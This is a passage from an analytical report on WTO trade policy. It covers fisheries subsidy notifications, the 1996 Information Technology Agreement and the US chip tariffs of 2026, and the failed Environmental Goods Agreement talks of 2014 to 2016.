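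Ramsammy expects subsidies for distant-water fishing to take up much of the negotiations in 2027. A stricter rule on these subsidies would answer complaints from India and the Pacific islands, and apparently from the United States too. But China and the EU would have to give up the flexibility that makes the current draft easy for them to accept.

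## Whether members report their subsidies

A stricter rule on distant-water fishing would be hard to enforce unless governments could find out what subsidies other members pay. The WTO relies on each member to declare its own subsidies in a formal report to a WTO committee, called a notification. Fewer than half of the members have filed the notification due in June 2025.

### What a government has to report

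Under Article 25 of the WTO's SCM Agreement, every member must report each specific subsidy in its territory, including those that provinces and cities pay. Reports are due by 30 June each year. The treaty requires a full report every third year and updates in between, but in practice members file a full report every two years. A government with nothing to report must confirm this in writing, and this "nil" notification counts as a filing.

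The committee that oversees the SCM Agreement has a standard questionnaire with ten items, which Mong and Xiang reproduce in *Methodological Paper for the WTO New and Full Subsidy Notifications Database*. Suppose that Arvik, the invented rich country with a $400 million fuel subsidy, fills it in. Arvik names the programme and the law behind it, explains that boat owners get a tax refund, and gives the yearly total and the refund's start and end dates. It should also supply statistics that help others judge the effect on trade, such as production and exports over the past three years, but it may choose which ones. None of the ten items covers which boats got the money or how the fish stocks are doing.

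Some members skipped, merged or reworded questions in their reports for 2021. Mong and Xiang, who work for the WTO Secretariat, had to match answers to questions by hand when they turned the reports into a database. They warn against counting the entries to see how many subsidies a country has, because the same programme sometimes appears twice under slightly different names.

### How many members file

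By 30 October 2026, 16 months after the deadline, 73 members had filed their 2025 subsidy reports and 93 had not, according to the WTO's *Transparency remains core priority in work of subsidies committee* (2026). The filing rate was 44%, compared with 77% for the 1995 reports.

The EU and its member states make up a large part of the 44%. The tally counts them as 28 members, and all 28 have filed. Among the other 138 members, only 45, or about 33%, have filed.

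The fall from 77% is harder to interpret, because governments have had three decades to send in late reports for 1995. It is fairer to compare reports that were equally overdue when counted. The table uses one count from October 2016, published by Steel Market Update (2016), and two from 2026. The 2026 figures for the older reports date from April and come from World Trade Scanner's *WTO Flags Poor Subsidy Reporting Compliance, Urges Transparency* (2026).

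| Time since the deadline | Members missing in October 2016 | Members missing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 89 (2015 reports) | 93 (2025 reports) |
| About 3 years | 63 (2013 reports) | 78 (2023 reports) |
| About 5 years | 57 (2011 reports) | 80 (2021 reports) |

Members' reporting record after 16 months is only slightly worse than it was a decade ago. The bigger change is that fewer governments file after that. The number of missing 2015 reports eventually fell from 89 to 57, according to All Ag News' *Half of WTO Members Haven't Filed Subsidy Reports*. WTTL's *Turmoil at WTO over Subsidy Notifications and Environmental Policy Investigations* puts the number of missing 2023 reports at 90 in 2024, and by April 2026 the number had fallen only to 78.

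Many members, often poorer countries, have never filed a report, according to the US Commerce Department's *2025 Annual Subsidy Enforcement Report to Congress* (2025). Some large economies are also very late. In May 2023, almost two years after the 2021 deadline, Mong and Xiang's database held reports from 64 members but none from India, Indonesia or Russia.

### Why governments don't report

Weak administration is part of the explanation. The official who writes the report has to get figures from other ministries, and often from provinces, that may have no interest in helping. At the October 2026 meeting, members acknowledged problems with staffing and coordination. The WTO Secretariat runs workshops for officials from developing countries and helps them draft their reports. The committee's chair also plans a webinar on using AI tools for the task.

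Yet only nine of the 33 members invited to receive this help in the November 2026 round had said they would take part. A government with few subsidies could also send a short report, and one with none could send a nil notification. Article 25 contains no penalty for failing to file, so many governments probably treat the report as a low priority, and the chair can do little more than send reminders.

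Governments may also fear giving evidence against themselves. Under Article 25, reporting a subsidy does not prejudge whether it is legal, but a rival could still use the reported facts to bring a WTO case or impose a countervailing duty, an extra tariff that offsets a subsidy on imported goods. Arvik's report would give a rival the name of the law, the amount and the type of recipient.

This fear doesn't explain the missing reports very well, since China, the EU, Japan and the United States face more trade cases than most members, yet all filed for 2025. It better explains what large subsidisers leave out of the reports they file.

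### When another government reports the subsidy

A member that discovers an unreported subsidy can ask the government responsible to report it. If that government doesn't do so promptly, the member can report the subsidy to the committee, which is called a counter-notification.

In October 2011, the United States told the WTO about subsidy programmes that China and India had not reported. USTR's *United States Details China and India Subsidy Programs in Submission to WTO* (2011) counts nearly 200 Chinese programmes and 50 Indian ones. India had recently filed its first report in almost ten years, which covered three programmes. China had filed one report since joining the WTO in 2001, and it included no subsidies from provincial or local governments.

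The American list, published as the WTO's *Request from the United States to China Pursuant to Article 25.10* (2011), contains more than 100 measures from those lower levels of government. Of these, 83 belonged to one national campaign to promote famous export brands. The United States had an interest in making China look bad, but it gave the titles of the measures, usually with document numbers, and offered copies to the WTO, so others could check them.

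The amounts of money are much harder to compare. The US Commerce Department mentions Chinese government investment funds that aimed to raise more than $1.8 trillion for strategic industries and had reportedly raised about $1 trillion. But a fund's investment is a subsidy only if its terms are better than the market would offer, so these totals don't measure the subsidies China failed to report.

China's reporting improved for a while. It filed a second report later in 2011 and a third in 2015, the year of a third American counter-notification, which the US Commerce Department (2016) describes. In July 2016, China reported some local subsidies for the first time, although many of those programmes had already ended after the United States challenged them. By then or soon after, the United States had counter-notified more than 400 Chinese measures, according to the US Commerce Department (2017).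 China's 2019 report covered about 500 programmes, including at least two from every province.

China's July 2023 report covered just over 150 programmes, and the US Commerce Department complains that most were for social welfare or were others China had no duty to report. The department also accuses China of leaving out important support for steel, aluminium, chips and fishing over the years, while reporting many trivial programmes. A staff shortage would not easily explain that pattern.

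Counter-notification takes a lot of work. The United States employs subsidy analysts who read Mandarin, and it drew much of its 2011 list of subsidies from earlier trade investigations and disputes. It left out subsidies to individual companies because it had learned about them from confidential business information. A small coastal state that wanted to expose a foreign fleet's fuel refunds would have far less expertise and evidence to draw on.

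### Deadlines, penalties and outside estimates

Any member can also send another written questions about a subsidy. The other government must answer "as quickly as possible", but many questions go unanswered for years. In 2011 the United States proposed fixed deadlines, which China, Russia, India, South Africa and Brazil, among others, considered too burdensome. The United States then offered voluntary targets, and by 2024 it was asking members only to try to answer within 90 days. Only China, India and Russia objected at the October 2023 meeting, but decisions require consensus, so their objections blocked the proposal.

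Another American proposal would require a government to answer questions about subsidies missing from its report. The EU, Japan and five others co-sponsored it. The Commerce Department says China is the only member that refuses to answer such questions. China and Russia have opposed the proposal, arguing that it would create new obligations.

The United States has sought penalties too. Ministers did not agree to its proposal at the Buenos Aires conference in 2017, so it tried again in November 2018 with the EU and Japan among its co-sponsors. The penalties would have included a bar on chairing WTO bodies and higher contributions to the WTO's budget. The sponsors revised the plan in 2019, and IISD's *As WTO Talks Continue on Subsidy Reform Initiatives, Concerns Persist* notes that the plan also encouraged developing countries to ask for help with their reports. Members have not adopted the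 plan.

*Notification and Transparency Issues in the WTO and the US November 2018* (2019), a South Centre paper, objects that no member, including the United States, the EU and Japan, fully meets its reporting duties under all the WTO agreements. A more practical objection is that penalties for late filing would fall mainly on small and poor members, while a large subsidiser could avoid them by sending an incomplete report on time.

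Outside sources can fill some of the gaps. Global Trade Alert, an independent monitoring project based in Switzerland, records subsidies and other trade measures from public sources. The OECD has studied support for industries such as aluminium and semiconductors, including cheap loans and investments from state-owned companies. Other governments may struggle to identify these as subsidies.

These databases help a government decide where to look, but other governments have no duty to accept their figures. The databases also depend partly on what governments publish, as with the OECD's incomplete figures on fuel support for fishing.

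### What the 2022 Agreement adds

Article 8 of the 2022 Agreement asks for much of what the ordinary questionnaire leaves out. When a member reports a fishing subsidy under the SCM Agreement, it must now state what kind of fishing the money supports. "To the extent possible", it must also report:

- the condition of the fish stocks
- the conservation measures in place
- the capacity of the fleet
- the catch by species
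- the names and identification numbers of the subsidised vessels

The vessel names could matter most for enforcement. In the *Grey Petrel* example, if Country C had reported only the total cost of its fuel refunds, Country A might never have learned that C was subsidising the ship, and could not have checked whether the payments stopped. C could still leave out the ship's name by arguing that it was not possible to provide it.

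Least-developed members, and developing members with no more than 0.8% of the world's catch, may provide the items on this list every four years.

Members must also report separately to the fisheries committee. Each year they must list the vessels and operators they have found engaging in IUU fishing. They had one year from the Agreement's entry into force, until September 2026, to describe their fisheries laws and explain how they were applying the bans. They must also give details of the regional fisheries bodies they belong to.

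### The October 2026 review

The fisheries committee reviewed notifications for the first time on 29 October 2026. By then, 28 members had filed 78 notifications, according to the WTO. World Trade Scanner's *WTO Fisheries Subsidy Panel Holds First Meet* reports that only 12 members had filed in the spring.

The share of parties that have filed depends on how one counts the EU. The Agreement's 123 acceptances include 27 for the EU's member states, but the EU files once on behalf of them all. If the EU counts as one party, 28 of 97 parties have filed, or 29%. If its 27 states count separately, the share is 54 of 123, or 44%. The lower figure better reflects how many governments are doing the reporting. On that count, 69 parties had filed nothing, although some, such as India, had joined only months earlier.

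The committee reviewed 34 of the 78 notifications, from 20 members:

| Subject | Notifications | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of regional fisheries bodies | 17 | 17, including China, the EU, Japan, South Korea and the United States |
| Vessels and operators found in IUU fishing | 11 | 11, including China, Canada and the United Kingdom |
| Fisheries laws and steps to apply the Agreement | 6 | Albania, Costa Rica and Switzerland |

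Half of the notifications reviewed concerned regional bodies, whose membership is usually public. These were the only notifications the committee reviewed from the EU, Japan, South Korea and the United States, four of the five largest subsidisers. The committee reviewed only three governments' accounts of how they were applying the bans, and one of the three was Switzerland, which is landlocked. Some of the missing information may be in the other 44 notifications.

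The lists of offenders are also hard to interpret, because a short list could mean that a country has little illegal fishing or that it rarely investigates. The committee was still discussing draft templates for notifications at the October meeting, so members had been filing without an agreed format.

None of the 34 notifications covered the subsidies themselves, because members report those to the SCM committee. The next full subsidy reports, the first since the Agreement entered into force, are due by 30 June 2027. If members keep to the two-year cycle, the following reports will be due on 30 June 2029, 11 weeks before the Agreement is set to expire. Members may therefore have only one round of subsidy data when they decide whether to keep the Agreement, and many will probably file that round late.

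## The 1996 Information Technology Agreement and deals among most of the trade

Tariffs are much easier to check than subsidies, because governments publish them and an importer soon notices if customs charges too much. A group of WTO members can also cut tariffs without the consent of all 166. The best-known deal of this kind is the Information Technology Agreement of 1996, which abolished tariffs on computers, chips and telecoms equipment. Governments borrowed its design when they began talks on environmental goods in 2014.

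### Why 90% of the trade is enough

Because of the most-favoured-nation rule, a country that stays out of such a deal can keep its own tariffs while its exporters sell duty-free to the participants, as the website WTO Plurilaterals explains. Economists call this free riding.

A critical-mass agreement limits free riding by taking effect only once its participants account for most world trade in the products it covers. The 1996 agreement set the threshold at about 90%. Workshop slides from APEC, a forum of Pacific Rim economies, describe this threshold as a way to limit free riding.

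Suppose world trade in a product is worth $100 billion a year and every country charges a 5% tariff. A group of countries with 60% of the trade wants to abolish the tariff. One large country has another 30%, and small countries that won't join have the last 10%. The group's members import $31 billion from each other, $25 billion from the large country and $4 billion from the small ones. The large country imports $25 billion from the group and $5 billion from the small countries.

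| | Large country joins | Large country stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world trade covered | 90% | 60% |
| Participants' duty-free imports | $90 billion | $60 billion |
| From other participants | $81 billion | $31 billion |
| From outsiders | $9 billion | $29 billion |
| Outsiders' share | 10% | 48% |

If the large country joins, the participants give up $450 million a year in tariffs on outsiders' goods, but their own exporters save $4.05 billion. If it stays out, outsiders save $1.45 billion, almost as much as the $1.55 billion that the participants' exporters save.

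The threshold also gives the large country a reason to join. If the others went ahead without it, its exporters would save $1.25 billion a year while it kept its own tariff, and joining would save them nothing more. With a 90% threshold, there is no deal if the large country stays out, and its exporters keep paying tariffs. A country with 1% of the trade can still free ride, but this costs the others very little.

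The drawback is that any country with much more than 10% of the trade can block the deal or demand major concessions for joining, such as the removal of a product it wants to protect.

Free riding does less economic harm than the table suggests. The arithmetic behind it counts a tariff cut as a sacrifice, as trade negotiators usually do, but a participant's own buyers benefit from cheaper imports wherever they come from.

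### Meeting the deadline

The United States and the EU settled their terms at the WTO's Singapore conference on 12 December 1996 and then pressed Asian economies to join, according to Third World Network's *EU, US agree terms of IT pact benefitting them*. The next day, 14 governments, counting the EU as one, issued the WTO's *Ministerial Declaration on Trade in Information Technology Products* (1996). They already accounted for "well over 80 per cent" of trade in these products, and they gave themselves until 1 April 1997 to raise that share to about 90%.

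If the total fell "somewhat short" of 90%, participants could consider the extent to which the countries that accounted for most of their own trade in these products had joined. They didn't need this leeway. By early April they had approved 25 tariff schedules covering more than 92% of the trade, according to the WTO's *Agreement on the Implementation of the Ministerial Declaration on Trade* (1997). New participants included India, Malaysia and Thailand.

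Each participant had to show the others a draft of its new schedule, and they approved the drafts by consensus, so they could check one another's promises before carrying out their own. The cuts came in four equal steps between July 1997 and January 2000, so a tariff of 8% fell to 6%, 4%, 2% and then zero. Some developing countries got more time.

The agreement later grew to 82 WTO members, which account for about 97% of trade in IT products, according to the WTO's *Information Technology Agreement*. Mexico and Brazil stayed out in 1997 but still gained duty-free access to the participants' markets.

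### Listing goods by code and by description

One of the declaration's two product lists, Attachment A, identifies products by customs code. Some entries cover a whole heading, such as 8542 for integrated circuits. Others, called ex-outs, cover only part of a code. The entry "ex 8472 90", for example, frees cash machines from duty but not the other office machines that share their code.

Attachment B describes products in words and covers them whatever their customs code. It includes network equipment, some flat screens and set-top boxes. Descriptions are more flexible than codes, which may not suit later products. However, customs officers can apply a code quickly, while governments can argue about what a description means.

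They did so over set-top boxes. Attachment B describes a device "incorporating a modem for gaining access to the Internet". Ten years later, many boxes could also record television on a hard disk, and some connected to the internet without a traditional modem. Many computer screens had gained a digital socket that also worked with a DVD player. The EU treated many of these goods as video equipment and charged a tariff of about 14%. It also charged 6% on some office machines that could print, scan, copy and fax.

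The United States, Japan and Taiwan brought a WTO case against the EU in 2008, *EC–IT Products*. The EU argued that the goods had new functions and that participants should negotiate whether to add them to the agreement. In August 2010, the panel ruled against the EU on all three product groups. It found that the EU's existing promises covered many of the goods, including set-top boxes that could record or that used newer kinds of connection. Neither side appealed, and the EU changed its rules in 2011.

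The EU had a reasonable argument about the modem, since the word is in the text, and the declaration expressly excludes televisions. But if every extra socket or hard disk created a new product, the duty-free list would shrink as the goods on it improved. The ICC (2016), a global business organisation, took the same view. The panel compared each product with the wording of the EU's tariff schedule and did not bring every later invention under the agreement. A government that promises zero duty on a broad description therefore still can't be sure which products the promise will cover in 20 years.

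The declaration lets participants add products only by consensus, and for 18 years they added none. A smaller group negotiated a separate expansion. AFP's *WTO strikes 'landmark' deal to cut tariffs on IT products* (2015) describes three years of talks that often stalled before governments agreed in July 2015 to cover 201 more products, including touch screens, video games and GPS systems. They completed the deal that December. According to the Hinrich Foundation's *Information technology agreement 2.0* (2016), the deal had 24 participants representing 53 WTO members.

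Trade in the 201 products was worth $1.3 trillion a year, which AFP puts at 7% of world trade and the WTO's *Information Technology Agreement* (2016) puts at nearly 10% of trade in goods. The lower figure fits the size of world trade at the time better. Governments are still joining the expansion. Panama asked to join in November 2026, according to the WTO's *Panama submits request to join Expansion of the Information Technology Agreement* (2026).

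Even after participants agree to cover a product, it can be hard to classify in a tariff schedule. In May 2025, they were only starting to resolve classification problems with 22 products, according to the WTO's *Members seek to broaden ITA participation, examine links with AI and e-commerce*.

### How much trade it created

Trade in information technology grew from $1.2 trillion to more than $5 trillion in about 20 years, according to the Hinrich Foundation, which promotes trade and calls the agreement a boon. Trade in all goods roughly tripled over the same period. Other changes may also have contributed to the growth in information technology trade, since chips became far cheaper and more powerful, the internet spread, and China joined both the WTO and the agreement. The starting figure is also uncertain. A record from the Irish parliament, Oireachtas (1997), puts the trade covered by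 the agreement at nearly $600 billion, half the foundation's figure, presumably because it includes fewer products or counts them differently.

A rough calculation suggests a more modest effect. Abolishing a 5% tariff lowers the price to the buyer by about 5%. If buyers import 3% more for every 1% fall in price, trade rises by about 15%. That would be a good result for a single agreement, but a small part of a fourfold increase.

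Cheaper equipment may also help the countries that import it. In testimony to the US Congress supporting the agreement, Ezell (2026) cites a review of research which found that a 1% increase in a country's stock of information and communications technology raises its GDP by 0.06%. The review does not show how much equipment countries bought because of the agreement.

India regrets joining the agreement and stayed out of its 2015 expansion. Its commerce ministry has said that the agreement almost wiped out India's IT industry, meaning hardware makers, and that China gained the most.

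Duty-free imports can't be the whole explanation, because China abolished the same tariffs and became the largest exporter. One of India's difficulties was that it let in finished computers duty-free but still taxed some of the parts and materials for making them. Suppose an Indian factory imported $400 of parts for each computer and paid a 10% duty on half of them. It would pay $20 per computer in duty, which a foreign factory selling finished computers in India would avoid. India could have abolished those duties itself, though it would have lost some revenue. Meanwhile, its software exporters could buy cheaper computers.

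India later charged duties of up to 20% on mobile phones and some other equipment. The EU, Japan and Taiwan challenged them at the WTO, and India replied that its 1990s promises did not cover such modern products. Panels ruled largely against India in April 2023, and it appealed two of the rulings to the defunct Appellate Body. Other participants have questioned Egypt's extra duties on phones, according to eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership, but Indonesia has removed its phone tariffs.

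### AI hardware and the US chip tariff

The 1996 list covers much of the equipment in an AI data centre, although nobody wrote it with AI in mind. It includes processors, memory chips, servers and their circuit boards, network equipment, fibre-optic cable and many of the machines that make chips. It leaves out ordinary batteries, fans and heat exchangers, which data centres need for power and cooling. It applies only to goods, so it doesn't cover a chatbot used over the internet, which doesn't pass through customs.

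At a WTO seminar in June, China's ambassador urged members to study adding new AI-enabling products to the agreement, according to *世贸组织研讨会聚焦信息技术协定支持人工智能发展* (焦, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Changing the 1996 list would require a consensus that includes the United States, which has been moving in the other direction.

On 15 January 2026, the United States imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips and products containing them. The proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), applies to three customs codes for computer equipment. All three are in Attachment A, so the United States has promised zero duty on them. The tariff on a $30,000 circuit board in the affected group is now $7,500. The proclamation cites national security, but the tariff breaks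 the US promise unless an exception in WTO law permits it.

So far the tariff has affected little trade. Within the three codes, it covers only chips in two narrow bands of computing speed and memory bandwidth. The main targets are Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to Supply Chain Dive. The tariff does not apply to chips faster than the upper limit. It also exempts products for large US data centres, research, start-ups and several other uses. The law firm White & Case, in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, interprets it as aimed at products not intended for use in the United States. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that the country imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026 and paid no meaningful amount of the tariff on them.

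That could change, because the proclamation planned a second phase with broader tariffs. In Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*, the US commerce secretary said a broad chip tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States. The data-centre exemption was still under review in October, according to *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) by CCIA, a technology lobby group. CCIA estimates that a 25% tariff on chips and servers would act like a 15.6% tax on building data centres.

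In November, the US government also proposed tariffs on 14 trading partners over what it considers excess industrial capacity. Reuters' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026) reports that the rates would differ by country and could not take effect before a hearing on 25 January 2027. According to 羅 (2026), in *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免*, the draft for Taiwan exempts servers and chips but would tax separately shipped power supplies, batteries and fans unless they are for civil aircraft. Power supplies for computers are on the 1996 list, so this tariff would break another US promise of zero duty.

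The other participants have no easy way to respond under the agreement if the United States taxes most of its chip imports. Their own zero tariffs would stay in place, because they applied the 90% test only once, in 1997. They can't single out American chips for a tariff without WTO permission to retaliate, and the United States could delay that permission indefinitely by appealing to the Appellate Body it keeps empty.

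### The conditions behind the deal

In 1996, a few governments accounted for most of the trade. The first 14 needed less than ten percentage points more to reach the threshold, and no single government outside the deal had a large enough share to block it. If production had been spread over 60 countries, or if one reluctant country had held a quarter of the trade, less than four months would probably not have been enough time to reach the threshold.

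Companies wanted the deal as well. The Irish parliamentary record describes it as "driven by industry itself". Electronics firms buy parts from one country, assemble them in another and sell the product in a third. If a $100 chip crosses three borders with a 5% tariff at each, governments collect about $15 on the chip alone. Such a firm gains from tariff cuts by its own government as well as by foreign ones.

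Most of the early participants also expected to gain both as buyers and as sellers. India gained mainly as a buyer, and its government came to regret the bargain. The United States has also begun to judge the trade differently. In the January proclamation, its government complains that the country fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs. Cheap imports are no longer clearly a gain for a government that wants to make more of its own chips.

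It also helped that governments could check the promise by reading a tariff schedule and that most of the products were easy to recognise. Participants still litigated over screens and set-top boxes to which manufacturers had added a few functions.

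## The Environmental Goods Agreement talks of 2014 to 2016 and their collapse

The governments that tried to repeat the 1996 deal for environmental goods started with an existing short list of products. In September 2012, the 21 APEC economies agreed to cap their tariffs on 54 environmental goods, such as filtering machinery and bamboo flooring, at 5% by the end of 2015. The promise was voluntary and required little of most of them, because tariffs on these goods averaged only 2.6%, according to *The role of an Environmental Goods Agreement in the quest to improve* (de Melo and Solleder, 2019).

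WTO ministers had called for lower barriers to trade in environmental goods in 2001, but members could not agree on which goods qualified. The APEC list offered a way around that disagreement. On 24 January 2014, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, 14 WTO members announced that they would negotiate among themselves. Negotiations began on 8 July. The 14 accounted for 86% of world trade in environmental goods, according to USTR's *United States and WTO Partners Announce Launch of Negotiations* (2014). In USTR's *Joint Statement Regarding the Launch of the Environmental Goods Agreement Negotiations* (2014), they promised to extend the benefits to all WTO members once a critical mass had joined.

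### Who took part

Israel joined in January 2015 and Turkey and Iceland in March, bringing the number of participants to 17, according to Global Affairs Canada's *WTO Environmental Goods Agreement (EGA)*. Later reports give either 17 or 18, depending on whether they list Liechtenstein separately from Switzerland, with which it shares a customs union. The EU was one participant but counted as 29 WTO members (itself and its 28 member states at the time). Adding the other 17 participants, with Liechtenstein listed separately, gives the WTO's figure of 46 members.

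China and Costa Rica were the only developing countries among the original 14. Akin Gump's *Group of WTO Members Launches Negotiations to Liberalize Trade in Environmental Goods* (2014) noted that Brazil, India and Indonesia, which were all trying to build renewable energy industries, stayed out. The usual explanation was that developing countries wanted to protect young industries, or disliked rich countries taking one subject out of the wider Doha Round. Wu argued instead, in *Why Developing Countries Won't Negotiate* (2014), that most of them had little to gain. Few exported many of the goods under discussion, and those that did could benefit from other countries' tariff cuts without making their own.

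India's reasons fit both explanations. CSIS's *Environmental Goods Agreement*, a 2021 study for which the Washington think tank interviewed negotiators, describes an analysis by India's Export-Import Bank, which found that India could free ride, that most of its green exports went to countries outside the talks, and that joining would threaten its manufacturers. Brazil worried about its ethanol industry.

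Poorer countries would also have had to adjust much more than richer ones. De Melo and Solleder estimate that abolishing tariffs on environmental goods would raise low-income countries' imports of them by 15%, compared with 1% for high-income countries. Some poorer countries also rely on tariffs for revenue.

### From 650 products to 304

In the first five rounds, participants nominated products by category, such as air pollution control or renewable energy. They then spent more than a year shortening the list.

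| Date | Main draft list | What China reportedly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | About 650 products | |
| September 2015 | About 450 | |
| April 2016 | About 350 | No more than 140 to 150 |
| August 2016 | 304 | About 50 |
| 4 December 2016 | About 300 | 231 |

The Chinese figures for April and August come from unnamed envoys. *WTO environmental-goods pluri vs climate change accord* (Kanth, 2016) reports that in April China also wanted to reduce tariffs without abolishing them, and asked for special treatment as a developing country. China hinted that its participation depended on admission to separate talks on services, which the United States and Japan opposed.

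China then hosted the G20, a group of large economies, and the group's trade ministers agreed in Shanghai in July to aim for a deal by the end of the year. On 30 August, envoys tentatively accepted the 304-line draft as a basis for further work. One envoy doubted that China would engage on so many products, according to Kanth's *Talks to finalize EGA intensify but deal remains uncertain*.

### How much trade the deal had to cover

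Participants decided by consensus, so any of them could reject the product list. They also disagreed about how much of world trade they needed to cover before the agreement could take effect. CSIS reports that drafts contained both 80% and 90%. China preferred 90% and wanted to count imports as well as exports, which would have required India to join. The others could not proceed without China because they would have fallen short of even 80%.

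China also proposed a "snapback", which would let participants restore their tariffs if trade between them fell below 70% of world trade in the products and an outsider had at least 3%. In the earlier example of a tariff deal, the group had 90% of world trade, and trade between its members made up 81% of the world total. By the same arithmetic, trade between members would fall below 70% once the group's share dropped to about 83%. If participants had measured the trigger this way, moderate growth in outsiders' trade could have undone the deal.

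The negotiators also had not agreed on a timetable for removing tariffs. The United States wanted most tariffs to end as soon as the agreement started, while China wanted five or seven years for 40% of the products. China also asked to keep tariffs of up to 5% on a few goods, which De Melo and Solleder put at 11 tariff lines, about 5% of the products on China's final list.

### The last weekend

Ministers and senior officials arrived in Geneva on 3 December 2016, after a final week of talks. The US trade representative, Michael Froman, and the EU trade commissioner, Cecilia Malmström, chaired the meeting and produced a revised product list. Malmström said most countries thought they could live with it.

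A senior negotiator quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *US, China, EU couldn't agree on what "environmental goods" should get lower* said that China presented its own list at 11 a.m. on Sunday, when the others had already agreed on many points. CSIS reports that China had removed gas turbines, certain electric motors, gas controls and parts for solar panels. Business Recorder's *EU accuses China of wrecking 'green' goods deal* (2016) reports that it had included electric bicycles. Malmström said, "They took away many of our priorities."

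Some disputes did not involve China. Canada and New Zealand disagreed with Japan and Taiwan over sustainable lumber, and wood pallets and high-tech batteries were also disputed. But the meeting ended because participants could not agree on which of two lists to use. Raja's *No deal at EGA talks, no date for resumption either* reports that one participant said neither list had won consensus, even as a basis for more talks.

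In their joint statement, USTR's *Statement of Ambassador Michael Froman and Commissioner Cecilia Malmstrom* (2016), the chairs blamed nobody and set no date for another meeting. Malmström, however, told reporters that China's list had come too late to work on. According to Fortune's *European Union and China Stumble on Bicycle Imports, Environmental Products* (2016), China's commerce ministry said it had made great efforts to be flexible and attributed the failure to "differences on key issues". Most of the detail about that Sunday comes from governments that opposed China's list.

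### Why bicycles mattered

Everyone CSIS interviewed immediately named bicycles as the central problem. China wanted the agreement to cover whole bicycles and all their parts. The EU refused, although a bicycle is more clearly an environmental good than a gas turbine is.

The EU's bicycle industry employs about 90,000 people. Since 1993, anti-dumping duties, which are extra tariffs on goods that exporters sell at unfairly low prices, have protected it. The duty on Chinese bicycles began at 30.6% and later rose to 48.5%. The EU also charged an ordinary tariff of about 14.6% on bicycles and parts from most countries.

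The agreement would have abolished only the ordinary tariff. At the later duty rate, the importer of a €200 Chinese bicycle pays about €29 in ordinary tariff, which the deal would have removed, and €97 in anti-dumping duty, which would have remained. The dispute therefore looks smaller than its reputation, but European manufacturers still had reason to worry. Anti-dumping duties need periodic renewal, whereas the EU would have found it hard to reverse a promise of zero tariffs. The agreement would also have let in bicycles from other countries duty-free.

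Malmström said bicycles had become "totemic" for China and nobody else, and that the EU already had quite cheap ones. An EU negotiator told CSIS that the EU might have compromised, especially on parts, if China had made concessions elsewhere. The EU's refusal struck the Chinese as protectionism and damaged the EU's credibility as a champion of green trade. But bicycles alone can't explain the collapse, because China's list also removed products that mattered to other participants.

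### Did China want a deal?

Some negotiators suspected that China meant its objections to make the talks fail. They noted that it had sent a vice-minister, Wang Shouwen, instead of the commerce minister. The late list supports their suspicion, since the parties could not have negotiated hundreds of changes in an afternoon.

Yet China had wanted a much shorter list since at least April. If the envoys' figures are right, its offer of 231 products was a large move toward the other participants. The offer's timing ruled out a deal that Sunday but doesn't explain why they couldn't finish in the new year.

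China had a better reason to be reluctant, because it had higher tariffs to remove than the United States, the EU or Japan. De Melo and Solleder found that China's tariffs on a list of 411 products from earlier WTO talks averaged 6.1% in 2015, compared with 0.8% for the United States, 0.7% for the EU and 0.2% for Japan. On a $1 million shipment taxed at the average rate, abolishing the tariff would save an American exporter to China about $61,000 and a Chinese exporter to the United States about $8,000. De Melo and Solleder describe what was on offer as "crumbs".

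This imbalance helps explain why China cared so much about bicycles. They were among its few competitive exports that still faced a substantial tariff in rich countries. If the EU kept them off the list, China would be opening its own market for little in return. It would still gain something, because according to one study that CSIS cites, the deal would raise its exports of environmental goods by 9.8%, or $27 billion.

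Free riding was also a bigger problem for China than for the others. An Indian company would have saved very little on sales to the EU or Japan, where tariffs were already close to zero, but considerably more on sales to China. Chinese exporters would still have faced India's tariffs, such as close to 8% on fuel cells, so China had good reason to want India in the deal. But participants already had nearly 90% of world exports, and accounts of the final weekend describe a fight over products, not over India or Brazil.

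### The change of president

Donald Trump won the US presidential election between the last two rounds. The Obama administration wanted to finish before it left office, and some experts told CSIS that it had tried to do too much too quickly. Some also believed that China ended the talks to avoid having to renegotiate with Trump. There is no evidence that China was reacting to Trump's telephone call with Taiwan's leader two days earlier, and Malmström declined to comment when reporters asked about it.

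A deal reached in December 2016 could still have failed after Trump took office in January, because his trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, was not interested in this kind of agreement. USTR's *Environmental Goods Agreement* puts US exports of environmental goods at $238 billion in 2015, and world trade in them at nearly $1 trillion. Without the United States, the participants' share of that trade would have dropped from nearly 90% to about 66%, well below either proposed threshold. China would have made concessions for an agreement that the next US government might never have put into effect.

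The unequal tariffs seem to best explain China's resistance, and the EU's position on bicycles made the bargain worse for China. The election explains why the talks ended after the weekend meeting failed, when they might otherwise only have been delayed.

### What the deal would have been worth

CSIS cites estimates that the agreement would have increased trade in environmental goods by $24 billion a year, or about 2.4% of the $1 trillion that governments usually quoted for that trade. This is less than the $27 billion projected for Chinese exports alone, so the studies must have used different products or assumptions. A small gain is plausible because tariffs were already low. For the same reason, a European Commission assessment, based on the APEC list and an earlier list from nine governments, did not predict a broad economic effect.

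Estimates of savings for US households are based on the assumption that lower tariffs would make goods such as efficient light bulbs, window films and bicycles cheaper. De Melo and Solleder give a saving of $485 million a year and CSIS gives $845 million, apparently from the same research. Either figure comes to less than $7 per household.

That research estimated that switching to more efficient bulbs would save 238 million kilowatt-hours of electricity. De Melo and Solleder equate this with 120% of the greenhouse gas emissions from coal in Maine, a state that burns very little coal. If coal plants had generated all of that electricity, the saving would be about 240,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or roughly 0.005% of US emissions. The estimate covers only light bulbs in one country, so it doesn't measure the potential effect of the whole agreement.

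Larger gains were available outside the talks. Developing countries that stayed out had higher tariffs, and participants had excluded product standards, licensing rules and other non-tariff barriers from the talks. De Melo and Solleder cite a rough estimate that these barriers and tariffs together gave participants' industries four to ten times as much protection as tariffs alone. The estimate counts every such rule as a barrier, although some rules protect consumers or the environment.

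### Attempts to restart

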